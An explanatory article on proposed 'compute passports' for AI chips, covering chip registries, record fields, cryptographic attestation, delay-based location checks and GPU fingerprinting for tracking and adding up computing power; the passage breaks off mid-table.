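# Compute passports: recording the origin of AI hardware and adding up its computing power

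## What is a compute passport, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A compute passport is a proposed record for a single computing device, such as a chip in a data centre. It would show where the device came from, who holds it, and how much computing it can do or has done. A regulator would add up the computing recorded for many devices, and a total above a set limit would trigger oversight, such as a reporting requirement or an inspection. Passports are meant to let governments find out who is gathering enough computing power to build the most capable AI systems, without relying on what companies tell them.

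No known paper or law defines "compute passport" in this sense. The closest thing in name is the *AI Model Passport* (2025), a framework for tracing the data and systems behind AI models in health care. That passport belongs to a model, which is a file that people can copy, while a compute passport would belong to a piece of hardware. Its components come from separate proposals for registering chip owners, measuring what chips do, and adding up computing power across sites. These components are at very different stages of readiness.

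### Capacity and use

People in AI use "compute" to mean either processing power or the total number of operations a job took. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Amounts of computing are measured in FLOP, and rates in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Large AI systems do most of this arithmetic on chips called AI accelerators. The work splits into many small calculations that can run at the same time, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that accelerators handle such parallel work far better than ordinary processors do. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centres, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

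Accelerators differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. (Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process.) Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is a convention; for example, a chip with no 8-bit mode is counted at its 16-bit speed.

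An H100-equivalent measures hardware's capacity, or how much computing it could do at full speed, which can be far more than it actually does. In a 2026 overview, Epoch AI lists an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest known AI data centre, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. The same overview puts the largest known training run, for the language model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, the New Carlisle site could perform that many operations in a little over eight days. Real training runs well below peak speed, so a few weeks is a more realistic guess. But the site's capacity is the same whether it spends those weeks training such a model, answering the public's questions with an existing one, or standing idle.

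Most of the companies that build the most capable models rent the chips they use rather than own them, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, so even a complete list of owners would miss much of what a regulator cares about. For the same reason, Epoch AI separately estimates the computing power available to developers in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

### Why policymakers look to compute

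*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the case. It starts from the observation that compute strongly affects what AI systems can do. The compute that developers used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, and researchers had found that basic measures of performance improve fairly smoothly as compute rises. Data, algorithms and talent matter too, but compute is much easier to govern, and the paper gives four reasons why.

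The first is that large amounts of compute are hard to hide. They estimated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The point is stronger now, since the New Carlisle site has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, over forty times as much. They conceded that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models are running in it.

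Authorities can also withhold chips. Whoever physically holds a chip can disconnect it, and two people cannot use the same processing power at once. Published algorithms are harder to withhold. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power is easier to count than the other inputs to AI development. Chips are discrete objects with measurable speeds, memory and connections, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team.

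The last reason is that the supply chain is concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the same argument, reporting that TSMC still made about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Ownership is also fairly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

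This argument gives stronger support to the claim that compute can be governed than to the claim that it indicates how dangerous a system is. Sastry and colleagues call compute a good high-level proxy for the risk from general-purpose systems, but say it may work badly for narrow ones. They also want small-scale computing left out of any controls. A passport for every device could in principle cover far more than the data-centre chips they had in mind.

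### What regulators cannot see

The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports above a higher threshold. The UK relies on voluntary agreements with developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the three approaches and finds that all of them depend on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is accurate, or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. This is a problem even if developers are honest, because a regulator cannot tell an honest figure from a false one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise holds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification.

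Knowledge of the chips themselves is patchy too. The fullest public estimate of the world's stock, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents. With no register to consult, the researchers carefully built it from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and media reports. Such a count goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI reported that Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, a line of AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

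The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes these controls as hard to target well because exporters and Commerce Department officials lack reliable information. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 high-performance GPUs into China in 2024. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because there is no list of chips to check it against. Manufacturers don't know much more than officials do. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), vendors lose track of GPUs after shipping them, and today's GPUs have no trustworthy mechanism for monitoring their use.

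It would be wrong to conclude that the information does not exist. A good deal of it does, in scattered hands:

- Manufacturers already put unique numbers on advanced AI chips, as an Anthropic employee noted in a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk. The blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, argues that TSMC very probably has a complete record of the ones it made. That is an inference about the company, which has not published such a record.
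- Cloud companies know what their customers consume, because they bill for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that data already widely available to these companies can probably verify how much compute a job used. Ansari points out the limit: each company sees only its own customers, and nobody sums across companies or covers chips that a developer keeps on its own premises.
- Some governments have begun to ask. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In the United States, a requirement for location tracking on exported chips was still a bill in October, as Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) reports.

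So a large part of the problem is combining records that different parties keep for their own reasons, in a form an outsider can trust.

### The three parts

The compute passport is an attempt at that joining up, and it has three parts.

The passport's record of a chip's origin and holder comes from proposals for a chip registry, a database of who holds which AI chips. In the version Asterisk published, the registry would store each chip's number with its owner's name, update the entry at every sale, and track damaged and retired chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar international registry.

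A compute passport could record a chip's capacity or its use. Capacity is easier to record because it follows from the chip model, while recording use requires measuring what the chip did. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reliably verifying how chips were used, including which ones trained an AI model and for how long, among the field's unsolved problems. It also warns that some solutions could enable far-reaching monitoring and control of chips.

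The closest thing in current law to a rule for adding devices together is probably the US export rule of November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the total can come from one data centre or from several "linked" ones that share resources or workloads. Exporters must obtain and keep records of the data centre's own checks on its customers, as the rule does not use compute passports.

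The parts depend on one another. Suppose the limit is 750 H100s, roughly the threshold in that US rule, and a company keeps 400 in one city and another 400 in a second city under a subsidiary's name. Neither site reaches the limit. To count all 800, a regulator has to know that one company controls both batches, know the capacity of each chip, and have a rule that adds the two sites together. If the company rents the chips, the record names the owner as the holder, so the regulator also needs a record of who uses them.

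### How far the comparison with a passport goes

The first part of the scheme resembles a travel passport. A government issues the passport, which records the holder's place and date of birth. *The cryptography behind electronic passports* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that the chip inside a modern passport uses cryptography to prevent forgery and copying. A border officer can rely on the passport because it is hard to fake and its photograph ties it to the traveller. A regulator would similarly want to be confident that an AI chip's record is genuine and belongs to that particular chip.

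A compute passport differs from a travel passport in three ways. A travel passport identifies the person who acts, but a chip does the work of whoever sends it instructions. That may be the owner, someone renting the chip or an intruder, and the chip's identity doesn't show which. Unlike people, chips also change owners. Finally, border officials have no reason to combine travellers' records, but the records of single chips would be of little interest until someone added them up.

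Car registration papers are perhaps a closer analogy for a compute passport, and Asterisk cites cars, company shares and fissile material as precedents for a chip registry. The papers name the car's keeper, the engine size measures its capacity, and the odometer records its use, but an inspector with all three would still not know who had been driving.

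## What would the record for one device contain?

Since the 1990s, US exporters of powerful computers have filed reports that resemble the first entry in a compute passport. The rule printed in the Federal Register (1998), the US government's official journal, required model and serial numbers. The current version, in eCFR's *High performance computers*, covers sales to a listed group of countries. By the end of the month after the export, the exporter must report the date, the carrier, the end-user's name and address, and each machine's model number, serial number and rated performance. The rule doesn't require later updates, so if the buyer resells the computer, the report still gives the first buyer's address.

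A compute passport would start with much the same facts and be kept up to date. The table below combines fields from several proposals for tracking chips, none of which includes every field. Where the proposals don't specify who would write or check an entry, the table lists the most likely candidate.

| Field | Who would write it | Who or what could check it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed facts** | | | |
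| Maker and model | Chip designer | Published specifications | Looking up what the chip can do |
| Serial number | Chip designer or factory | An inspector with the device in hand | Tying the record to one object |
| Date and place of manufacture | Factory | Auditors with the factory's output logs | Establishing origin and total production |
| Rated performance | Chip designer | Independent speed tests | Working out capacity |
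| Memory size and speed | Chip designer | Independent speed tests | Applying export limits |
| **Events** | | | |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer | Each party's entry against the other's | Knowing who holds the chip |
| Export | Exporter | Customs and shipping documents | Enforcing export controls |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | On-site inspectors | Linking the chip to a server and a building |
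| Repair | Operator or repair firm | The maker's warranty records | Following swapped parts |
| Scrapping, loss or theft | Last holder | Recyclers' receipts, police reports | Taking dead chips out of the total |
| **Changing state** | | | |
| Holder | Owner | Company registers | Deciding whose total the chip counts towards |
| Location | Operator | Inspectors or a remote check | Spotting diversion |
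| Firmware version | Operator or the device | Chip designer | Knowing whether security features are up to date |
| Cluster membership | Operator | Network plans, cloud billing records | Finding chips that can work on one job |
| Computing done | Operator or a meter on the chip | Power and billing records | Measuring use as well as capacity |

The fields get harder to fill in further down the table. Makers already have the fixed facts. Most events leave commercial paperwork, but it is spread across many companies' files. The current state is the hardest to fill in because it can change from day to day and often only the operator knows it.

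### Facts fixed at the factory

Very few companies would have to record the fixed facts. The research group Convergence Analysis found in a 2024 study of a possible US registration rule that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government could cover nearly all sales by dealing with two or three companies. Most other chip designers rented out access to their chips instead of selling them. A register would miss those chips if it opened each record at the first sale, so it would have to open the record at the factory.

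A regulator could look up performance and memory from the model number, but the number must be exact because makers sell similar versions of the same chip. Nvidia's H800, designed for the Chinese market, kept most of the H100's arithmetic speed for AI but had slower links to other chips. The two would have looked equivalent in a passport that listed only arithmetic speed.

Export law already uses more than one measure. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the January 2026 US rule on chip sales to China limits "total processing performance" to 21,000 and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, to 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The H100's is about 15,800.

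The serial number is the most important entry because every other entry depends on it, though it is the least useful on its own. Asterisk describes the numbers on today's AI chips as relatively hard to remove. Someone could still copy a number onto another object, and the usual proposed solution is a secret key inside the chip.

### Events in the chip's life

The seller and the buyer both need to record a sale. If only the seller had to, it could report a sale to a company that never received the chip and keep using the chip itself. If only the buyer had to, a buyer with something to hide would not report the sale. When both entries are required, a sale can be falsified only if both parties lie or one person controls both companies, so the register also needs to record who ultimately controls each buyer.

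Smuggled chips have passed through uncredentialed companies, so a register with a company name at each step would help an investigator only if somebody had checked those companies. C4ADS (2026), a US group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips through such companies between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

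Scrapping is probably the easiest event to fake, because an owner who wants a chip to vanish from the register can report it destroyed. A regulator might accept that report for a single chip, but should ask for the recycler's paperwork if an owner claims to have thrown away several hundred working GPUs worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

### The current state

The record should have at least three fields for a chip's holder, because one company may own the chip, another may house it, and a third may rent it. In the inspections described in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), an owner without physical access to a chip has to arrange the inspection with whoever has access. Rentals are harder to record, since some last only an hour. A central register could hardly log them all, so it would make more sense for cloud companies to keep the details and report large customers.

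According to Ansari, cloud companies already collect data including chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout and power draw. These data show fairly well which chips belong to a cluster and give a rough idea of how much computing was done. A trustworthy count made by the chip itself is much further off. The H100 has counters for its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research and development.

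The location field needs two entries, one for where the chip is supposed to be and one for where it is. According to CNAS, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, lacks even a record of where chips are supposed to be. Researchers have proposed remote checks of a chip's actual location, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends pairing such checks with a central registry.

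### Chip, card or server?

A data-centre GPU is a packaged chip, with memory beside it, mounted on a card or module. A common type of server holds eight of them. A regulator could attach the record to the chip, the card or module, or the server, and the choice affects the totals.

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill to track exported AI chips, covers chips, computers, and products that contain either. This makes sense for export control, because a smuggler can move any of them. But it would risk double counting when adding up computing power, because a server with eight GPUs could appear as nine products.

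One record per server would mean an eighth as many records, and it would match the way many customers buy. But it would not show when GPUs inside the server were replaced. CNAS estimates that roughly 5% of AI chips in data centres fail each year. The specification for Nvidia's A100 implies a failure rate below 1%, and the researchers raised it fivefold because an older GPU had failed about five times as often in a supercomputer as its own specification implied. If 5% is right, a site with 100,000 GPUs replaces about 5,000 a year, or 14 a day. An operator could also report GPUs as faulty one at a time, have them repaired, and fit them into a second, unregistered server.

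Cards have a similar weakness, because a workshop with the right equipment can move a chip to a new board, and the old board's serial number then no longer identifies that chip. The packaged chip is therefore the best unit to record, with its card and server listed in fields that can be updated. The number of chips can still be ambiguous, since Nvidia's B200 has two pieces of silicon in a single package and could reasonably be counted as one chip or two. This doesn't affect the total as long as the regulator adds up the operations per second in the rated-performance field instead of counting chips.

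The old supercomputer rule treats each whole machine as the unit, so it needed an added requirement that exporters also report parts that enhance a computer they shipped earlier.

### What the registry proposals ask for

All the proposals would record a chip's serial number, owner and transfers. They differ on which chips to include, who has to report, and whether the record should also cover what the chip is doing. Most of these differences arise because the proposals are meant to prevent different things.

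Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, writing for CNAS, propose a registry that would cover only exported chips, to catch smuggling into China. Exporters would supply the first data under a reporting rule like the one for supercomputers, and owners would then report when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip. Purchases of eight or fewer chips could be exempt as long as they remain a small part of the market.

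Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips from the registry at random and tell their owners to mail them at short notice to a nearby US government office. Staff there would read each chip's number, look for tampering and use the package receipts to check that it came from the right place.

Random checks can work with surprisingly few inspections. Suppose smugglers have taken 10,000 of a million registered chips. A chip picked at random then has a 99% chance of being where it should be, and the chance that *n* picks all turn out fine is 0.99^*n*. This drops to 10% at *n* = 229. So 229 inspections give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. In general, for *N* missing chips out of *S* and a confidence of *p*, the number of inspections is

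ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*).

To reach 90% confidence every six months, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000. This would disrupt data centres very little, since they would already be replacing about 100 of those 2,000 chips because of faults. But the estimate holds only if the smuggled chips are on the register and inspectors can detect any substitute.

Convergence Analysis asks for nearly the same fields, with manufacturers registering new chips and holders reporting transfers. Its main contribution is legal analysis. The US has long required American organisations to report transfers of items such as weapons, but it has no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. It could try to do so by extending the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology, and by threatening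 to cut off companies that refused. Convergence Analysis expects allies to object. The legal basis for the resale field is therefore weakest for sales between foreign companies, which is where smuggling happens.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most demanding version. Its aim is for governments to be able to halt large AI training runs, so they would need to know about every powerful chip in the world, including those that never cross a border. The paper proposes two records. Chipmakers would report production volumes, specifications and sales to a global supply registry, and inspectors would check those reports against factory logs and customs documents. A chain-of-custody database would hold each chip's serial number, ownership history, location and declared use, and outside auditors would visit the facilities.

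Keeping two records lets each be checked against the other. If makers report two million chips of some model and the custody database accounts for only 1.9 million, the other 100,000 need to be explained. Declared use is a weaker field because it is only the holder's statement of intent. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that auditors compare it with logs of what the chips did.

Legislators have asked for less. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported product's location and current end-user, and demand the data from companies with export licences. A later version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let it demand the data from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the exported chips. That version also exempts hardware not meant for AI data centres and everything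 inside the United States, so the record would leave out even giant American sites such as New Carlisle. Both texts say the department "may" keep the record, so it would not have to.

### Europe's product passports

The EU is introducing digital product passports for ordinary goods. Each is a set of data about a product, which people will usually open by scanning a QR code. CDE Almería's *Entra en funcionamiento el registro de pasaportes digitales de productos* lists the typical contents as origin, options for reuse, instructions and compliance with regulations. The EU opened a central registry for the passports on 20 July 2026. The European Commission's *New Digital Product Passport Registry goes live* (2026) includes ICT products (computing and communications equipment) among the groups the registry will support, but gives no date for them. The first deadline is 18 February 2027, for certain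 large batteries, and EU Retail Platform's *The Digital Product Passport Registry is now live* (2026) describes a phased introduction from then on.

The registry stores identifiers and a little related data, while companies keep the product information. This works well for looking up one tyre, but less well for a compute regulator, who would have to read thousands of records together to add up a company's chips. The central index would need to hold at least each device's holder and rated performance.

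For most goods, the passport describes the product but doesn't track what happens to it. The battery passport also tracks the individual battery. Under an annex to the European Union's Battery Regulation, the passport contains facts about the model that anyone may read, such as rated capacity, chemistry and carbon footprint. Data on the individual battery is open only to people with a legitimate interest. It includes the battery's state of health, its status (original, repurposed, re-used, remanufactured or waste), the number of charging cycles, accidents, and periodic readings of temperature and charge.

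A count of charging cycles resembles a count of computing done, since both measure how much work a device has performed. So EU law already accepts a usage record that stays with a single object. But the annex has no field for who holds the battery or where it is. A regulator of AI chips would need that information, even though a battery recycler or second-hand buyer does not.

### An invented example

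The record below is made up, but the chip's specifications are those of a real H100. The GPU has the serial number X-000417, 80 gigabytes of memory and a rated performance of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

| Date | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2024 | A factory in Taiwan completes the GPU | Maker |
| 20 April 2024 | A server builder buys it and fits it in server S-52 | Maker and server builder |
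| 15 May 2024 | A cloud company in Norway buys and imports the server | Exporter and cloud company |
| 1 June 2024 | The GPU starts work near Oslo in a cluster of 2,048 | Cloud company |
| 10 February 2025 | It develops a fault; another GPU takes its place in S-52 | Cloud company |
| 24 March 2025 | It returns from repair and goes into server S-90 | Repair firm and cloud company |
| 1 July 2025 | A German AI developer rents it for six months, with 1,023 others | Cloud company |
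| 31 August 2026 | It leaves service; computing done: 2.3×10^22 FLOP | Cloud company |
| 15 September 2026 | A dealer in Poland buys it | Cloud company and dealer |

The GPU was in service for 779 days. At full speed it could have performed about 6.7×10^22 operations in that time, but the example assumes it averaged 35% of full speed. About 430 GPUs with the same history would together reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

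A record for server S-52 would not have shown the GPU's move to S-90. And for the second half of 2025, a regulator relying on the owner's name would have looked in Norway, although the company deciding what the GPU did was in Germany.

### If the owner does not cooperate

If the Polish dealer sells the GPU to an undisclosed buyer and reports nothing, the fixed facts survive because the maker has its own copy. Every event up to September 2026 also survives, because the dealer can't alter what the cloud company and the others wrote. But the holder and location fields are now wrong, and nothing in the record shows it. The record also has no information on the GPU's new cluster and no further readings of how much computing the GPU has done.

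A regulator who knows that a chip is missing can still calculate an upper limit on its use, using only its rated performance and the date of its last reliable entry. The chip in this example could perform at most about 8.6×10^21 operations in 100 days. If 10,000 such chips went missing together, they could perform at most 8.6×10^25 operations in that time, or about 3×10^25 at the speed the example assumes. Even the lower figure is enough to train a model well above the EU's threshold.

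The remaining difficulty is noticing that a chip is missing. In CNAS's scheme, an owner who can't produce a chip selected for inspection faces an investigation, which can extend to previous owners. Investigators would start with the dealer's name, which is better than what they have today. C4ADS valued the 50 diverted shipments at about $13.4 million, or roughly 450 chips over three years at the roughly $30,000 per chip that the Chinese universities paid. The low end of CNAS's (2025) range for smuggling in 2024 alone is 10,000 chips, over twenty times as many.

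An owner can also appear to cooperate. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies that pass inspections by showing replica servers that don't work while the real chips are elsewhere. An inspector who only counts servers will miss this, but one who opens them and reads the serial numbers has a better chance of catching it, unless the replicas carry copies of the right numbers.

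## How could a device prove that a record is its own?

A secret key inside each chip would let an inspector tell a real GPU from a replica with a copied serial number. Nobody can read the key, but the chip can sign messages with it. A signed message about a chip's identity or state is called an attestation. CNAS notes that Google already uses a version of this technique to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and that chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features a regulator would need.

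### From the factory to the signed reply

Suppose a regulator wants to check GPU X-000417, the H100 in the invented record above. The first two steps happen before the sale, and the other three happen at every check.

1. The maker puts a secret key into the GPU, in a part of the circuitry that can calculate with the key but has no way to output it. The secret key has a matching public key, which anyone may see.
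2. The maker issues a certificate, a short file stating that this public key belongs to X-000417, and signs it with a key of its own.
3. The regulator sends the GPU a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
4. The GPU measures its firmware, the low-level software that starts it up and controls it. The measurement is a short code that comes out completely different if anyone changes even one character of the firmware. The GPU signs the challenge and the measurement together, and sends them back with its certificate.
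5. The regulator uses the maker's public key to check the certificate and the GPU's public key to check the reply. It confirms that the reply contains the challenge it has just sent, and compares the measurement with the maker's list of expected values.

A signature's arithmetic is easier to follow with small numbers. Suppose the GPU's secret key is 7 and its public key is the pair 3 and 33. The regulator sends the challenge 5. The GPU raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 14. The regulator cubes 14, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the challenge. The GPU needs its secret key to produce the reply, which the regulator can check using only the public key. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error, but real keys are too long for that. Many chips use different mathematics, but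 the regulator can still check their replies without knowing the secret key.

The certificate is needed because anybody could otherwise generate a pair of keys and claim they belong to X-000417. The challenge has to be fresh each time, or an owner could record one genuine reply and replay it for years. The firmware check guards against a genuine chip running altered software, which matters a great deal if the passport includes the chip's own count of the computing it has done. A failed firmware check is only weak grounds for suspicion, though, since the operator may have missed an update.

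The regulator also has to trust the maker, which must give each number to only one chip and keep its own signing key safe. A central register would help a little, because if two machines in different cities both replied as X-000417 on the same afternoon, the regulator would know that at least one was false.

### What a valid reply leaves open

A valid reply shows that a chip the maker certified as X-000417 was switched on at that moment, with firmware the maker recognises. The reply would have been the same whether the Norwegian cloud company was using the GPU, the German developer was renting it, or the Polish dealer had already sold it to an undisclosed buyer. So attestation can support the fixed facts and the firmware field, but the holder field still depends on what buyers and sellers report.

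Keys may help with the cluster field. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest encrypting the links between accelerators, which could help verify which chips work together. They present this as a research question, and it is a hard one because chip designs and network layouts vary.

The reply also doesn't include the chip's location, and its internet address is poor evidence of where it is. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that in October the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 GPUs, with their unique identifiers, at internet addresses registered in China. Lava cautioned that this wasn't definitive evidence that the GPUs were there, because traffic can pass through China on its way to hardware somewhere else.

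### Using delay to measure distance

A regulator can get better evidence from how quickly the signed reply arrives. A reference server in a known place sends the challenge and times the round trip. The chip can't be further away than a signal could have travelled in half that time, and signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

Brass and Aarne, in their 2024 report for the think tank IAPS, work through a case using real network timings. A Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest reference server is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the greatest possible distance is

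4.665 ms × 200 km/ms = 933 km.

No part of China is within 933 kilometres of Osaka, so the chip is not in China. (Part of North Korea is, but IAPS considers a quick reply from there extremely unlikely, given how few connections the country has.)

The regulator learns much less from a slow reply. In the second case, the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, and the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds each way. The chip could now be up to 4,848 kilometres away, a range that includes Shanghai but also all of Japan. The reply doesn't show that the chip is outside China, so the regulator has a reason to investigate. But chips that are where they should be can also reply slowly, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava,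 even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

Using several servers narrows the area down, since the chip must be within range of all of them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this to rented GPUs, for customers who can't rely on a cloud company's claim about where a machine is. The method rejects any claimed location that is too far from even one server. But the servers' own positions have to be right. Of the 169 servers that responded in the paper's test, one gave a physically impossible time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The method discarded that reading as inconsistent with the rest.

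Signals travel through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, but they can travel faster by other means. A regulator who wants a limit that no technology can beat has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The reply from Tokyo would then place the chip within about 1,400 kilometres of Osaka. That range includes Shanghai, about 1,370 kilometres away, so a chip that really was in Tokyo would fail the test. IAPS tried this with real timings and thought that such failures might occur in more than half of cases. IAPS accepts that a determined government could defeat the fibre-based version, but expects that version to deter ordinary companies and most firms that would cheat only if they could hide it. It compares the method to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

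El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), reporting on an article in IEEE Spectrum, likens the idea to Apple's Find My feature. The purpose is similar, but the method is less precise. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, compared with 3 to 100 metres for satellite positioning, though satellite positioning is easy to fake and works badly inside data centres. A limit of several hundred kilometres is enough to show that a chip in Tokyo isn't in China, but not to distinguish Gdańsk in Poland from Kaliningrad in Russia, roughly 100 kilometres away. It also can't show which building a chip is in, which a regulator would need to know to add up the chips at one site.

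### What the servers would cost

IAPS estimated that several dozen reference servers at most would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries. Most would be in East Asia and Eastern Europe, where a permitted city may be close to a restricted one. IAPS estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Each server would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so forty servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years.

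The institute has since raised its estimate to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Even the top figure would buy only about 400 AI chips at $30,000 each. A demonstration on H100s used servers that Google already rents out, so a regulator might not have to install many of its own.

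Physical inspections cost more. In a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen concluded that inspections and delay checks are the two best methods. A companion cost-benefit analysis found delay checks more cost-effective and recommended combining them with a few inspections. Inspecting by video is cheaper than visiting, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a video inspection is easier to stage.

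### Chips that do not reply

A chip can't reply to a challenge if it is in a warehouse, has broken down, has lost power or is in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. To a regulator, such a chip looks the same as one that a smuggler has disconnected.

There would be many innocent cases. At CNAS's estimated failure rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have around 575 away for repair at any moment if each repair took six weeks, as it did for X-000417. That is more than the roughly 450 chips in the diverted shipments that C4ADS traced over three years.

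Still, inspectors would need far fewer visits if they knew which chips didn't reply to delay checks. In the earlier example, 10,000 of a million registered chips were missing, and inspectors picking chips at random needed 229 visits to be 90% sure of finding at least one that was missing. If delay checks cleared 970,000 chips and the missing ones were all among the 30,000 that didn't reply, a third of those 30,000 would be missing, and the same formula gives six visits. This assumes that smugglers can't make a missing chip appear to reply, but it helps to explain why CSET recommends combining delay checks with inspections.

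Owners could reduce unexplained silences by declaring chips in storage or under repair, and inspectors could check some of those declarations. A stricter option, which both CNAS and O'Gara and colleagues discuss, is to design chips that stop working unless they periodically receive a new licence. A smuggler would then have less to gain from keeping a chip silent. But whoever issued the licences could also switch off lawful owners' chips, which is a much greater power than keeping a record of them.

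### Recognising a chip without a key

Both attestation and delay checks depend on the key staying secret. CNAS warns that makers of commercial chips don't usually secure them against a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and a chip's owner has that access for years. If somebody extracted the key from X-000417, another machine in Oslo could give the right replies while the GPU worked in another country. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering among the problems researchers still have to solve.

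Ansari argues that hardware for governance should be tamper-evident, but doesn't have to be tamper-proof. An attack might succeed, but it would leave marks that an inspector could find. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors look for similar signs of interference with nuclear equipment. This standard is more realistic for chips that sell in the millions, but it works only if somebody physically examines at least some of them.

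Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to identify a GPU without the key. Manufacturing leaves every GPU slightly different, and these differences affect its timing. An H200 has 132 processing blocks that work in parallel. Tee and Happel's program makes all the blocks try to add one to a shared counter at once, and each block records the value it reads there. The resulting list of values serves as the GPU's fingerprint, because it differs between GPUs but stays much the same when one GPU repeats the test.

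A single fingerprint would be no better than a serial number, because an owner could record it and send it again. So the program starts from a number called a seed, which sets which parts of each block are used and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different fingerprint. The maker would record a GPU's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it, and the regulator would later send one of those seeds as a challenge, using each seed only once.

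Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each GPU for each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They registered the fingerprints from eight of each ten runs, then tested the other two by matching each to the closest registered fingerprint.

| Method | Correct matches | 95% confidence interval | Error rate |
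|---|---|---|---|
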